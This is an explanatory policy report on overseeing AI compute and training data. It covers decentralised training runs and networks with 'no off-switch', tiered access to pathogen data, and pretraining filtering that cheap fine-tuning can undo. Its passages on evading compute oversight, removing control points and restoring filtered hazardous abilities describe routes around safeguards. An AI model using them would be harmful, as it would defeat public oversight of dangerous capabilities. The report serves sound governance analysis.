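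A rich company could therefore afford to split up a frontier run, but doing so would not hide much. Even the smallest of the 23 sites, at 300 megawatts, would be one of the world's larger data centres, and the company would need permits to lay the fibre across several states. Heim and Pilz similarly argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, even counting all their sites together, and that a government could follow those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went.

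Smaller distributed runs are harder to see. Low-communication methods make it much more feasible for a customer to evade cloud companies' separate checks by splitting one run among several providers. Kryś and colleagues expect such splitting to be difficult to detect unless the providers share information, although they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it. Rahman (2026) models hidden training in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and concludes that developers could stay below hardware thresholds at extra cost, but that chip registers, whistleblowing and inspections together would restore visibility.

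### Three runs over the internet

Volunteers were training small models together by 2021. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) recounts one run in which they took 22 days, on consumer hardware, to do what would have taken a server with eight older data-centre chips more than three months. Start-ups have since organised much larger runs, partly to offer a counterweight to the biggest AI companies. Three of them show how far the method has come:

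| Run | Date | Participants | Parameters and tokens | Training compute | How far below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Report published December 2024 | Up to 14 nodes at once, with 112 H100s | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 170 times |
| Covenant-72B | Report published March 2026 | At least 70 in all, about 17 at a time | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 21 times |
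| Pluralis-8B | 14 May to 23 June 2026; report published in July | 330 contributor nodes in all, about 60 at a time | 8.6 billion; 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 325 times |

The company Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1 and approved the participants in advance. Each node trained alone for about 38 minutes, then spent seven or eight minutes exchanging changes with the others. The *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) thanks 26 contributors, including companies such as Hugging Face and many others who appear only under online handles.

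*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval. Participants compressed their messages more than 146-fold, so an exchange took only 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training. Because participants could be careless or dishonest, a program called a validator tested whether their changes improved the model, and a blockchain network called Bittensor rewarded useful work. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on a widely used test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023. Llama 2 did better on several other tests.

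Participants in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, a server that few individuals own. Anyone could join in principle, but the participants were closer to small data centres than to hobbyists. At most 20 contributed at once, which at the usual minimum of eight each comes to 160 B200s, about half the number that triggers the November export rule for Chinese customers.

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes that Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind. It claims to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. Its challenge is based on parameter count, which is a poor guide to training compute, as Trinity Large showed.

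Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular picture of people lending their home computers. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55 percent of the contributor nodes used one of two Nvidia gaming cards, and most of the rest used workstation or smaller data-centre cards. The network processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a conventional cluster of H100s. But it was tiny, with a combined peak rate of about 4 × 10^16 operations per second, roughly that of 40 H100s, even including the machines run by the organising company, Pluralis Research. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in the run's 40 days would have required nearly 20,000 similar contributors at a time.

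The participants in each of these projects could have trained the same model more easily in other ways. At October 2026 prices, the same amount of computing on rented H100s would cost about $60,000 for Pluralis-8B, $115,000 for INTELLECT-1 and $900,000 for Covenant-72B. A malicious group with $10 million could therefore pay for about eleven runs the size of Covenant-72B without strangers' help. Decentralised training would add to the danger from such a group only if it used much more computing than the group could rent.

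### Training that needs fewer exchanges

Pre-training is the hardest stage of training to decentralise. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and is then trained to favour the more successful ones. Separate machines can generate these attempts using slightly outdated copies of the model and send back only the text. *INTELLECT-2*, a report from Prime Intellect, calls this stage "inherently more asynchronous" than earlier training, meaning that the machines do not have to wait for one another.

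In that project, *INTELLECT-2* (2025), contributors around the world helped improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. According to Epoch AI, the project used more than 800 nodes, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model. Kryś and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which the trained model seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they note that the decentralised method may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect carried out its next, larger run, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional centralised setting.

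If reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, that share could depend less on large sites and high-capacity fibre links. Transformer gives this as the main reason the current situation might not stay reassuring. Reinforcement learning still requires a strong pre-trained model to start from, which someone must train or publish.

### Whether scattered runs will catch up

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs. Decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, so the gap was shrinking by a factor of four each year. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up after

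ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 6.9 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 5.0 years

which means the end of 2030. Epoch AI itself gives five and a half years, which would fit a starting gap of about 2,000. It does not expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade.

The answer depends heavily on the growth rates:

| Yearly growth of decentralised runs | Yearly growth at the frontier | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
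| 20-fold | 4-fold | 4.3 |
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 10 |
| 5-fold | 5-fold | Never |

The 4-fold rate in the first row equals the doubling every six months that Ansari reports. The runs of 2026 give little sign that decentralised training kept up its earlier pace. Epoch AI placed the largest decentralised runs of 2025 and earlier between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Covenant-72B falls inside that range and Pluralis-8B below it. Growth of 20-fold a year from the top of the range would have led to a run of about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the middle of 2026. Two runs are too few to establish a slowdown, particularly as Pluralis chose to limit itself to 60 contributors at a time.

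Decentralised runs would reach a law's fixed threshold before they caught up with the frontier, because the frontier keeps moving. Starting from Covenant-72B, they would pass the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about one year if their compute grew 20-fold a year, or in just under two years if it grew 5-fold a year. All three runs in the table are already large enough that developers would have to declare them under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centres, decentralised projects limit how small a model regulation can reach. These projects are a much smaller problem for a regime that supervises only frontier runs than for one that tries to ban everything above 10^24 FLOP.

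For Epoch AI, the more serious obstacle is not the internet's speed but the difficulty of assembling enough chips. It makes two comparisons to judge how many a network might attract. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. Over 100 days, that would amount to

2.43 × 10^18 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

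or twice the European threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn against reading this figure as AI compute, because simulating proteins puts different demands on hardware. Folding@home's 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors would probably have achieved less in training a model.

The second comparison is Bitcoin, whose participants have built about $30 billion of equipment to earn the currency. Their specialised machines are useless for training, so the comparison is only about money. The same sum would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from the two cases that today's largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

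Those estimates differ by a factor of a hundred largely because people contribute more computing power for payment than out of goodwill. Bitcoin attracts capital because its participants expect a profit. A training network would need to offer something similar, but investors with good chips can already rent them to ordinary AI companies, which currently want all they can get. Covenant-72B attracted a few dozen participants by paying rewards, but a frontier run would need far more investment.

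### Stopping a run that has no owner

An authority that discovers a dangerous run in a data centre can order the operator to stop it or have the power cut. Kryś and colleagues describe a type of network in which neither measure would work. Its machines communicate directly, without a central server. New participants can join without permission, and the others check their contributions using cryptographic proofs. When a machine drops out, the rest reorganise and carry on. Current reporting laws would also be hard to apply, since they place duties on a developer and such a run might not have one.

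No training run had been fully leaderless in this sense when Kryś and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, and neither of the two later runs was. Covenant-72B depended on its validator to choose which contributions to use, and its participants exchanged files through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company. A court order to Cloudflare would at least have interrupted the run. Pluralis kept the first and last parts of its model on its own machines, so it could have ended the run by turning them off. It could also remove a participant by declining to renew the short-lived credentials that its admission service issued.

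Removing individual participants would have achieved much less. Contributors joined the Pluralis run 669 times and left 607 times. About two-thirds of the way through, many left at once, and training recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Networks designed to tolerate such departures will also keep training if police seize a few participants' computers.

Some developers want to go further and ensure that no participant ever possesses the whole model. *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes both training and using a model this way. The aim is commercial, since a model that nobody can copy keeps its value for the people who trained it. This design would also prevent a thief from stealing the parameters, a protection that ordinary open-weight models lack. But an inspector could not take a copy for testing, and the model could be withdrawn only by stopping enough of the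 network.

Running a model on a decentralised network might matter more than training it there. Running thousands of copies of a model normally takes a data centre, and an authority can instruct the data centre's operator. A leaderless network that could run models as well as train them would remove that point of control. According to Kryś and colleagues, people who work on decentralised AI recognise this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution.

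### Chips, money and people

Low-communication training changes where chips can be located, but a developer still needs at least as many of them. The supply chain therefore stays as visible as before, and a chip register would still record each chip's owner, wherever the chip is kept. For the same reason, Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant. Consumer hardware is the weak point, because Sastry and colleagues would exempt gaming cards from regulation, and those cards did much of the computation in the Pluralis run. Including them would mean registering millions of private buyers to watch for runs that have so far been very small.

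Paying for a large run also leaves records. By mid-2025, the best-known start-ups in this field had raised about $145 million between them, less than the $190 million it would cost to rent H100s for a single run at the Californian threshold. A frontier run would need far more, and its backers would probably have to deal with banks, chip sellers and power companies. Blockchain payments can hide a participant's name but are otherwise public. Lidin and colleagues counted Covenant-72B's participants by reading the Bittensor blockchain, as anyone else could.

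An open run also has to find its participants. Pluralis published a dashboard showing how many machines were taking part and where they were. Pluralis received requests to join from 612 different internet addresses and admitted 208. An investigator could have been among them. A group planning an attack could hardly advertise for helpers like this, and if it relied only on people it trusted, it would have to buy or rent most of the chips itself.

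## Whether training data can be overseen as compute can

Every training run needs data as well as chips, so an authority that cannot find the chips might try to control the data instead. This is nearly impossible for ordinary text. At about four bytes each, the 15.6 trillion tokens used for the largest Llama 3 model take up 62 terabytes and fit on a few hard drives, so storing them requires no special building or power supply that an inspector could look for.

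Text is also much harder to withhold than compute, because any number of people can train on copies of the same file. Sastry and colleagues call this a "copy problem", but still rate data as moderately excludable, presumably because an owner can keep unpublished data private. After publication, the owner can rely only on copyright, contracts and criminal law, which work poorly across borders. Sastry and colleagues also worry that such rules would hold back law-abiding developers while others ignored them.

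A developer can easily count the tokens in its training data, but the total is a poor measure of how dangerous the data is. A few thousand pages of virology could matter more to an attacker than a trillion tokens of news and recipes. No company dominates the supply of text the way ASML dominates the supply of chipmaking machines. Anyone can download FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, two large collections of web pages, for free.

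Some scientific data are easier to control. Measurements of how mutations change a virus's behaviour, for example, come only from laboratories with the right equipment and staff. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a post about a National Academies report, notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Officials could find many of the laboratories through their grants and permits, and could set conditions before the measurements are made. But a leaked file would be as easy to copy as any other.

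### Disclosure laws and the biological threshold

The main laws on AI training data require developers to disclose what they used. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, makes developers of generative AI publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. The EU AI Act imposes a similar duty for general-purpose models, and the Commission's template covers the main collections and the web domains that contributed most. Such a summary may help a copyright owner, but a biosecurity official could not use it to find out whether a huge collection of web pages included a few hundred hazardous papers. Neither law's disclosure duty stops a developer from training on those papers.

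xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block even the limited disclosure that the Californian law requires. It argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the district court refused a preliminary injunction and that the case went to appeal. According to CAIDP's guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, the appeal court's opinion was expected later in 2026.

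Executive Order 14110 used the type of data to decide which compute threshold applied. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, 10^23 operations, was a thousandth of the general one but still far above what AlphaFold needed. Models that learn from protein sequences can also fall below it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each. For the largest, this comes to

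6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.15 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP

or about an eighteenth of the threshold. Renting H100s for the run would cost roughly $11,000 at October 2026 prices. A threshold low enough to cover it would also apply to many university biology groups.

### Tiered access to pathogen data

More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on hazardous data at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose a detailed scheme. It sorts data into five levels according to what a model could learn from them:

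| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with a log of who uses the data |
| 2 | Traits that matter for pandemics in animals, such as the range of species a virus infects | Users with a verified identity |
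| 3 | Traits that matter for infection in humans, such as transmissibility | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Enhancement of such traits beyond those of known natural viruses | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing environment, which would run it on the data and release only checked results. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside, so the environment would need enough chips to train it. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform because small laboratories could not afford their own. Controlling data this way would therefore centralise some compute too.

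An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The rules would bind private companies as well as recipients of government grants, unlike much American research oversight. Bloomfield and colleagues think the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since open data cross borders freely.

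The scheme covers only future data, so existing virus sequences would stay public. Its value therefore depends on whether dangerous models need measurements of what viruses do as well as their genetic sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that these measurements are particularly important, but acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Maiwald and colleagues add to the doubt with models trained only on protein sequences, of which the larger ones were clearly better than the smaller ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* argues that restrictions could buy meaningful time, but that nobody is doing the empirical work to confirm it.

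### Removing hazardous text before training

A developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training set. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and others on data without documents related to biological threats.

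The main filter was a list of technical terms. The strict version removed every document containing at least two of them, about 8.4 percent of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored about half of them. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much compute as training.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models biology questions that serve as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge of weapons. A model could score 46 percent on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version in which a model could not compare the choices. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall. According to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*,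 a filtering study by Anthropic had similar results.

More importantly, the filtered models showed substantial resistance to an attacker undoing the filtering through fine-tuning, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. A few hundred steps or fewer had been enough to defeat earlier safeguards.

That is still very little compute. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs about $50 for someone who already has a suitable dataset and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues expect the dataset to be the greater obstacle. Their dataset is part of a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions. Filtering an open-weight model's training data therefore makes little difference to the compute an attacker needs, but it may force the attacker to find or assemble specialised data. Filtering would work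 better if those data were hard to get, which is a reason to combine it with tiered access.

A user can also give the model the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a relevant passage with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that human experts search the web for answers in their field better than novices, so a filtered model might, like a novice, make poorer use of what it finds. Nobody appears to have tested this directly in large models.

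### What later experiments found

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Removing tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing documents, and it worked better as models grew. In the largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, measured in compute.

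*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further and trained models against medical text during pre-training, in addition to filtering it out. To match an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles, the largest model, with 1 billion parameters, needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as one that had only been filtered. That was still only 2.1 million tokens, or about half a minute on one H100, though the model was still worse at medical questions at that point.

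The results for specialised biological models are less encouraging. When Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data, their models became worse at tasks involving such proteins and stayed about as good at other tasks. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. An attacker could easily find these sequences, because they are in public databases. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had also warned that attackers might recover abilities that filtering was meant to remove.

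In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether filtering caused the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* at all, since the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse in their tests. Filtering is therefore a cheap precaution whose lasting effect is uncertain, and a regulator should not treat a model as safe to publish only because it was filtered.

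Outsiders also cannot easily check what a developer has removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future. A law could require developers of powerful open-weight models to filter specified material and let auditors test the result. A malicious developer would ignore the law, but it would still cover the models that small actors are most likely to download.

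### Who would bear the cost

Restricting data means restricting what scientists may publish, and delays during an epidemic can lead to deaths. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the Bloomfield scheme would have worked in the first days of that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but somebody would have to recognise the outbreak and act quickly. Similar committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and researchers have complained of arbitrary refusals with little chance of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this experience as their reason for including deadlines and independent appeals.

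Deciding what to restrict is difficult too. Pannu, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, says there is "no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks", according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Jaime Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, considers it unresolved whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a wider range of biological data. Individual documents are also hard to classify. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of those it flagged were hazardous. Wrongly removing a harmless document from training data leaves a language model with slightly less general knowledge. But if officials used a similar classifier to decide what people may publish, more than half of the papers it stopped would be harmless.

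Data controls would also favour whoever already has the data. If a government restricted the collection of web text, established AI companies would keep the copies they have made, and new competitors would have to do without them. xAI's lawsuit shows how much such companies value datasets that their rivals lack. The Bloomfield scheme creates a similar but smaller advantage, because a company that had its own measurements before the rules began could keep using them freely while a start-up applied for access.

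Supporters reply that a narrow list would affect few people. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting a small set of pathogen data, reassessing the restrictions regularly, and keeping almost all other data open. This is a good answer for most scientists and nearly all software developers, who would never need the restricted data. It is less reassuring to virologists, who would bear most of the burden. A narrow list also protects less if models can learn the same things from unrestricted data.

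On present evidence, the data most worth controlling are new measurements of the traits that make viruses dangerous to people. Few laboratories produce these measurements, and a rule can apply before anyone copies them. They also matter most for small biological models, which take so little compute to train that they fall below compute thresholds. Specially assembled collections of weapons-related text may deserve similar protection, since they could help an attacker undo the filtering of an open-weight model. General web text and published sequences are already too widely held to control. There is no comparable set of data to control for cyberattacks, because the public code and bug reports that help a model attack software also help it find and repair flaws.

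## Libertarian objections to control of compute

The case for central oversight of compute assumes that preventing mass harm justifies the coercion required. Libertarians dispute this, arguing that controls would violate the rights of computer owners, that a regulator would know too little to use them well, that companies would influence the regulator, and that a government might later misuse its new powers. These arguments are independent of one another. The objection from rights would apply even to a wise and honest regulator, and the others may persuade people who do not believe in natural rights.

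### Owning a computer harms nobody

The argument from rights has three premises:

1. People may use what they own in any way that does not violate somebody else's rights.
2. Owning chips and training a model on them violates nobody's rights.
3. The state may use force only against people who have violated rights or are about to.

On the libertarian view, the state may not make an owner of computing hardware ask permission before a training run. *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, an article from the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, describes lawful access to computing as "not a privilege to be granted by the government" but an extension of rights that people already have. If one developer in a thousand would misuse a model, a licensing requirement makes the other 999 wait for permission even though they would not.

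The best reply comes from Robert Nozick, himself a libertarian. He argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that the only legitimate state is a minimal one, which only protects life, liberty, property and contracts. But he accepted that people may sometimes forbid a risky act before it has hurt anyone, which contradicts the third premise.

Nozick starts from a gap in the theory of natural rights. Killing someone violates their rights, but he found no principled way to decide how small a chance of killing them also does. One proposal is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size and call the act a violation if the result reaches a fixed value. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the fixed value could hardly be more than a penny's worth of harm, and many ordinary activities would exceed it.

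Catastrophes make this harder, because the calculation looks at each possible victim separately. Suppose that a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 15 percent of the world's 8 billion people. For any one person, the chance of dying is about one in 7 million, roughly a thousandth of the average yearly risk of dying on the roads. The expected number of deaths is still

10^-6 × 0.15 × (8 × 10^9) = 1,200

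A rule that requires only that the risk to each individual be tolerable could allow a training run that nobody would accept if its victims were known in advance.

Nozick considers three ways society can treat a risky act. It can forbid the act, allow it if the actor compensates those who are actually harmed, or allow it if the actor compensates everyone put at risk. Compensation afterwards does not work for mass death, since the dead cannot receive it and no developer could afford it. Paying everyone in advance would be enormously expensive to administer. Prohibition is therefore the only one of the three options left for a catastrophic risk.

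Under Nozick's principle of compensation, people who forbid a risky activity to make themselves safer must compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive. This person might have driven for a lifetime without hurting anyone, and now has to pay for taxis so that others can be safer. Driving is a normal part of life, so losing it leaves a person worse off than people ordinarily are. Those who gain the safety owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer they stop from using an efficient but very dangerous process near their homes. The manufacturer loses only its most profitable option.

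### Whether Nozick would permit a licence for large runs

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is more like the dangerous factory than like driving. Hardly anyone does one, and renting the chips alone would cost about $190 million at October 2026 prices. A company forbidden to do one can still train smaller models and sell services. If the risk is serious enough, Nozick's principle would allow a ban, and presumably also a licensing requirement, without compensating the company.

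Owners of small clusters have a better claim to compensation, because ordinary computing is part of normal life. If a rule with a low threshold cost 50,000 universities and businesses $100,000 a year each, compensating them would take $5 billion a year, or about 60 cents for each person in the world. Nozick expects that when a ban is worth less to the people it protects than it costs the people it restrains, the protected will not pay and the ban will not happen. Requiring compensation would therefore test whether supporters of a low threshold value the extra safety as much as they claim.

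The principle does not apply neatly to AI. Nozick admits that any unusual act can also be described as a common one (Russian roulette, for example, is a way of "having fun"), and a developer could describe a giant training run as ordinary computer use. The principle also fits accidents better than misuse. A model that escapes its developer's control does damage much as a dangerous factory does, but if a stranger downloads a model and uses it to attack somebody, the developer can argue that the stranger chose to attack.

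Nozick is stricter when each act is nearly harmless and only the total is dangerous. In a society without a government, he says, people may act together to stop all the acts, but nobody has the right to choose who may continue. They could agree to hand out a limited number of rights by lot, perhaps saleable ones, though each person would do better by staying out of the agreement while everyone else kept to it. A licensing agency that rations training runs at its own discretion makes the kind of choice Nozick rules out. A licence granted to every applicant who meets published safety conditions is easier to defend on his principles, provided each run it covers is dangerous on its own.

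The weak point in this argument is still the uncertainty about how dangerous frontier models are. Nozick does not say how risky an activity must be before prohibiting it is legitimate, and the evidence is unsettled on how much current models add to a small group's ability to do mass harm. He does mention that people might forbid a private method of punishing criminals either because they know it is dangerous or because nobody knows that it is safe. An advocate of oversight could argue that nobody knows frontier models are safe either, but most libertarians would resist a rule that made every inventor prove a new technology safe.

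Other libertarians reject Nozick's whole approach. Roy Childs and the economist Murray Rothbard wanted competing companies to provide protection and courts. In 1969, Childs wrote to the novelist Ayn Rand, who favoured a minimal state, to convert her to this "free market anarchism". He argued that a state which shuts down a rival protection service has started the use of force, and that one which tolerates the rival is no longer a state. Warren (2026) tells this history in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* and sides with the anarchists. Warren argues that Nozick's justification of the state fails at every step and that Nozick quietly treats rights as less than absolute.

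For free-market anarchists, no licensing agency could be legitimate, whatever compute threshold it chose. But they accept force in self-defence, so they too have to decide when a stranger's risky project counts as an attack. Competing protection companies would have to settle this, and a company whose customers liked the project might defend it.

### What a regulator cannot know

Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) supplies a different objection. Hayek was arguing against central planning of the economy. His example is tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, its price rises and thousands of buyers use less of it, though hardly any of them know what happened. No official could have collected everything those buyers know about their own workshops and told each of them how much to save. Applied to compute, the argument is:

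1. Whether a training run is worthwhile depends on facts scattered among developers, customers and chip owners.
2. Many of these facts are local and soon out of date, so nobody can assemble them in one office.
3. Prices and competition make use of them without anyone having to assemble them.

Therefore a regulator who fixes one limit for everybody will forbid valuable work and will often miss the dangerous kind.

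When H100 rental prices rose in early 2026, every customer had a reason to drop its least useful jobs, and no authority had to rank them. An official who sets a compute threshold has no comparable signal to guide the choice. The right threshold differs between kinds of model and falls each year, and researchers disagree about how fast. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* criticises the "arbitrary computational thresholds" of Executive Order 14110 and the discretion that such rules give agencies.

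Many libertarians favour permissionless innovation, the view that people should be free to develop and use new technology without asking first, and that the law should deal with harm when it occurs, mainly by making whoever caused it pay. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank, says in *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* that he has argued for a broad "freedom to innovate" for 34 years. Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, object to making researchers and entrepreneurs obtain a "permission slip". Hayek's reasoning supports their objection, because nobody can say in advance what a forbidden experiment would have discovered.

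Relying on prices leaves out harm to strangers. Somebody who rents 69 million hours of H100 time pays for chips, buildings and electricity, but not for the danger that the finished model may pose to others. A trader who learns that tin is scarce can profit by trading on that knowledge, which brings it into the price, but someone who learns that a model could help start an epidemic usually cannot profit by preventing it. Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts may be the best judges of scientific knowledge, although he added that somebody then has to choose the experts. How well a model can guide a novice through making a virus is closer to a scientific question than to one about local supplies of tin.

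Some forms of oversight also require regulators to know more than others. A regulator that requires reports needs only a rough idea of which training runs deserve attention, and the reports supply some of the missing facts. A regulator that grants licences has to judge a model that does not exist yet, and one that sets a cap has to decide how much computing should take place worldwide.

Saleable permits would only partly answer Hayek's objection. Developers would bid for the right to train, so permits would go to those who valued them most. Nozick called a similar scheme for pollution elegant, but noted that someone at the centre still has to choose the total. Hayek's objection therefore remains strong against caps, though it carries little weight against reporting requirements.

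### Who gains from a licence

Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise. George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971 by arguing that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The argument against licensing compute runs as follows:

1. Much of the cost of complying with a licence is the same for a large company as for a small one.
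2. Established companies have more at stake than the public in any one decision, and know more about the technology than the regulator does.
3. Regulators tend to adopt the views of the people they deal with most.

Therefore a licence would, over time, protect the companies that already have one.

The first premise is plain arithmetic. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million, they add about 1 percent to the rent for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but they more than double the cost of a run of 10^24. Delay could be worse. A start-up might rent 30,000 H100s for about 96 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If its licence arrived a month late and the chips stood idle, the wait would cost

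30,000 × 720 × $2.74 ≈ $59 million

or nearly a third of the price of the run. A large developer could use the same month to answer customers' queries on its chips. Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026) reports a similar warning from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative non-profit that drafts model bills for state legislators. ALEC thinks that broad licensing could raise barriers to entry and slow software development.

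Some of the evidence fits the theory. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models, when OpenAI had the leading one. But large companies have also lobbied for the opposite. In *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association of big internet companies, testified for a bill that would make licensing much harder. The Semiconductor Industry Association also criticised mandatory chip tracking. Companies that sell computing want more customers, while a leading developer may want fewer rivals. Either may also sincerely believe what it says about safety, so its motives can't be determined just from which policies it supports.

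There is no direct evidence on who would bear the cost of licensing, because no government has yet required a licence for training. Existing reporting laws mostly do not affect small developers, who cannot afford training runs above the thresholds.

Defenders of licensing can reply that regulatory capture depends on officials having favours to grant. If the threshold is high, the tests are public and officials must decide within a fixed time, they have little room to favour an established company. However, no agreed set of tests for dangerous models exists, so officials would rely on judgement and on experts from the companies they license. The absence of regulation has not kept competitors equal either, since five companies already own most AI compute. Capture is a serious objection to discretionary licences but a weak one to a register, because companies would not need officials' permission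 to train models.

### Powers that outlast their purpose

The last of the four arguments does not require anyone to doubt the regulator's present motives:

1. A system that can identify who uses large amounts of compute, and stop them, can serve surveillance or censorship as well as safety.
2. Some future government will want to use it that way.
3. That government can ignore, reinterpret or repeal the legal limits on its use.

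Therefore it is safer never to build the system.

Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013, makes the same point about software. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes his advice to design an app so that it has no "head that the state can point a gun at". Snowden also ridicules limits on the number of FLOP in a data centre. A chip that stops working unless an authority renews its allowance is a good example of what he fears. The authority could refuse to renew the allowance of a newspaper or an opposition party, and might claim that the delay was technical. Customer checks that record why each client wants its chips would also give the police a list of who is working on what.

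A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 shows that governments do use such leverage. According to Reason, Anthropic would not accept a contract unless the Defense Department promised not to use the company's models for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. The department labelled Anthropic a threat to the supply chain, which would have forced companies including Amazon, Google and Nvidia to stop doing business with it. Anthropic rents nearly all of its hardware, so losing those partners could have deprived it of most of its compute. A federal judge called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

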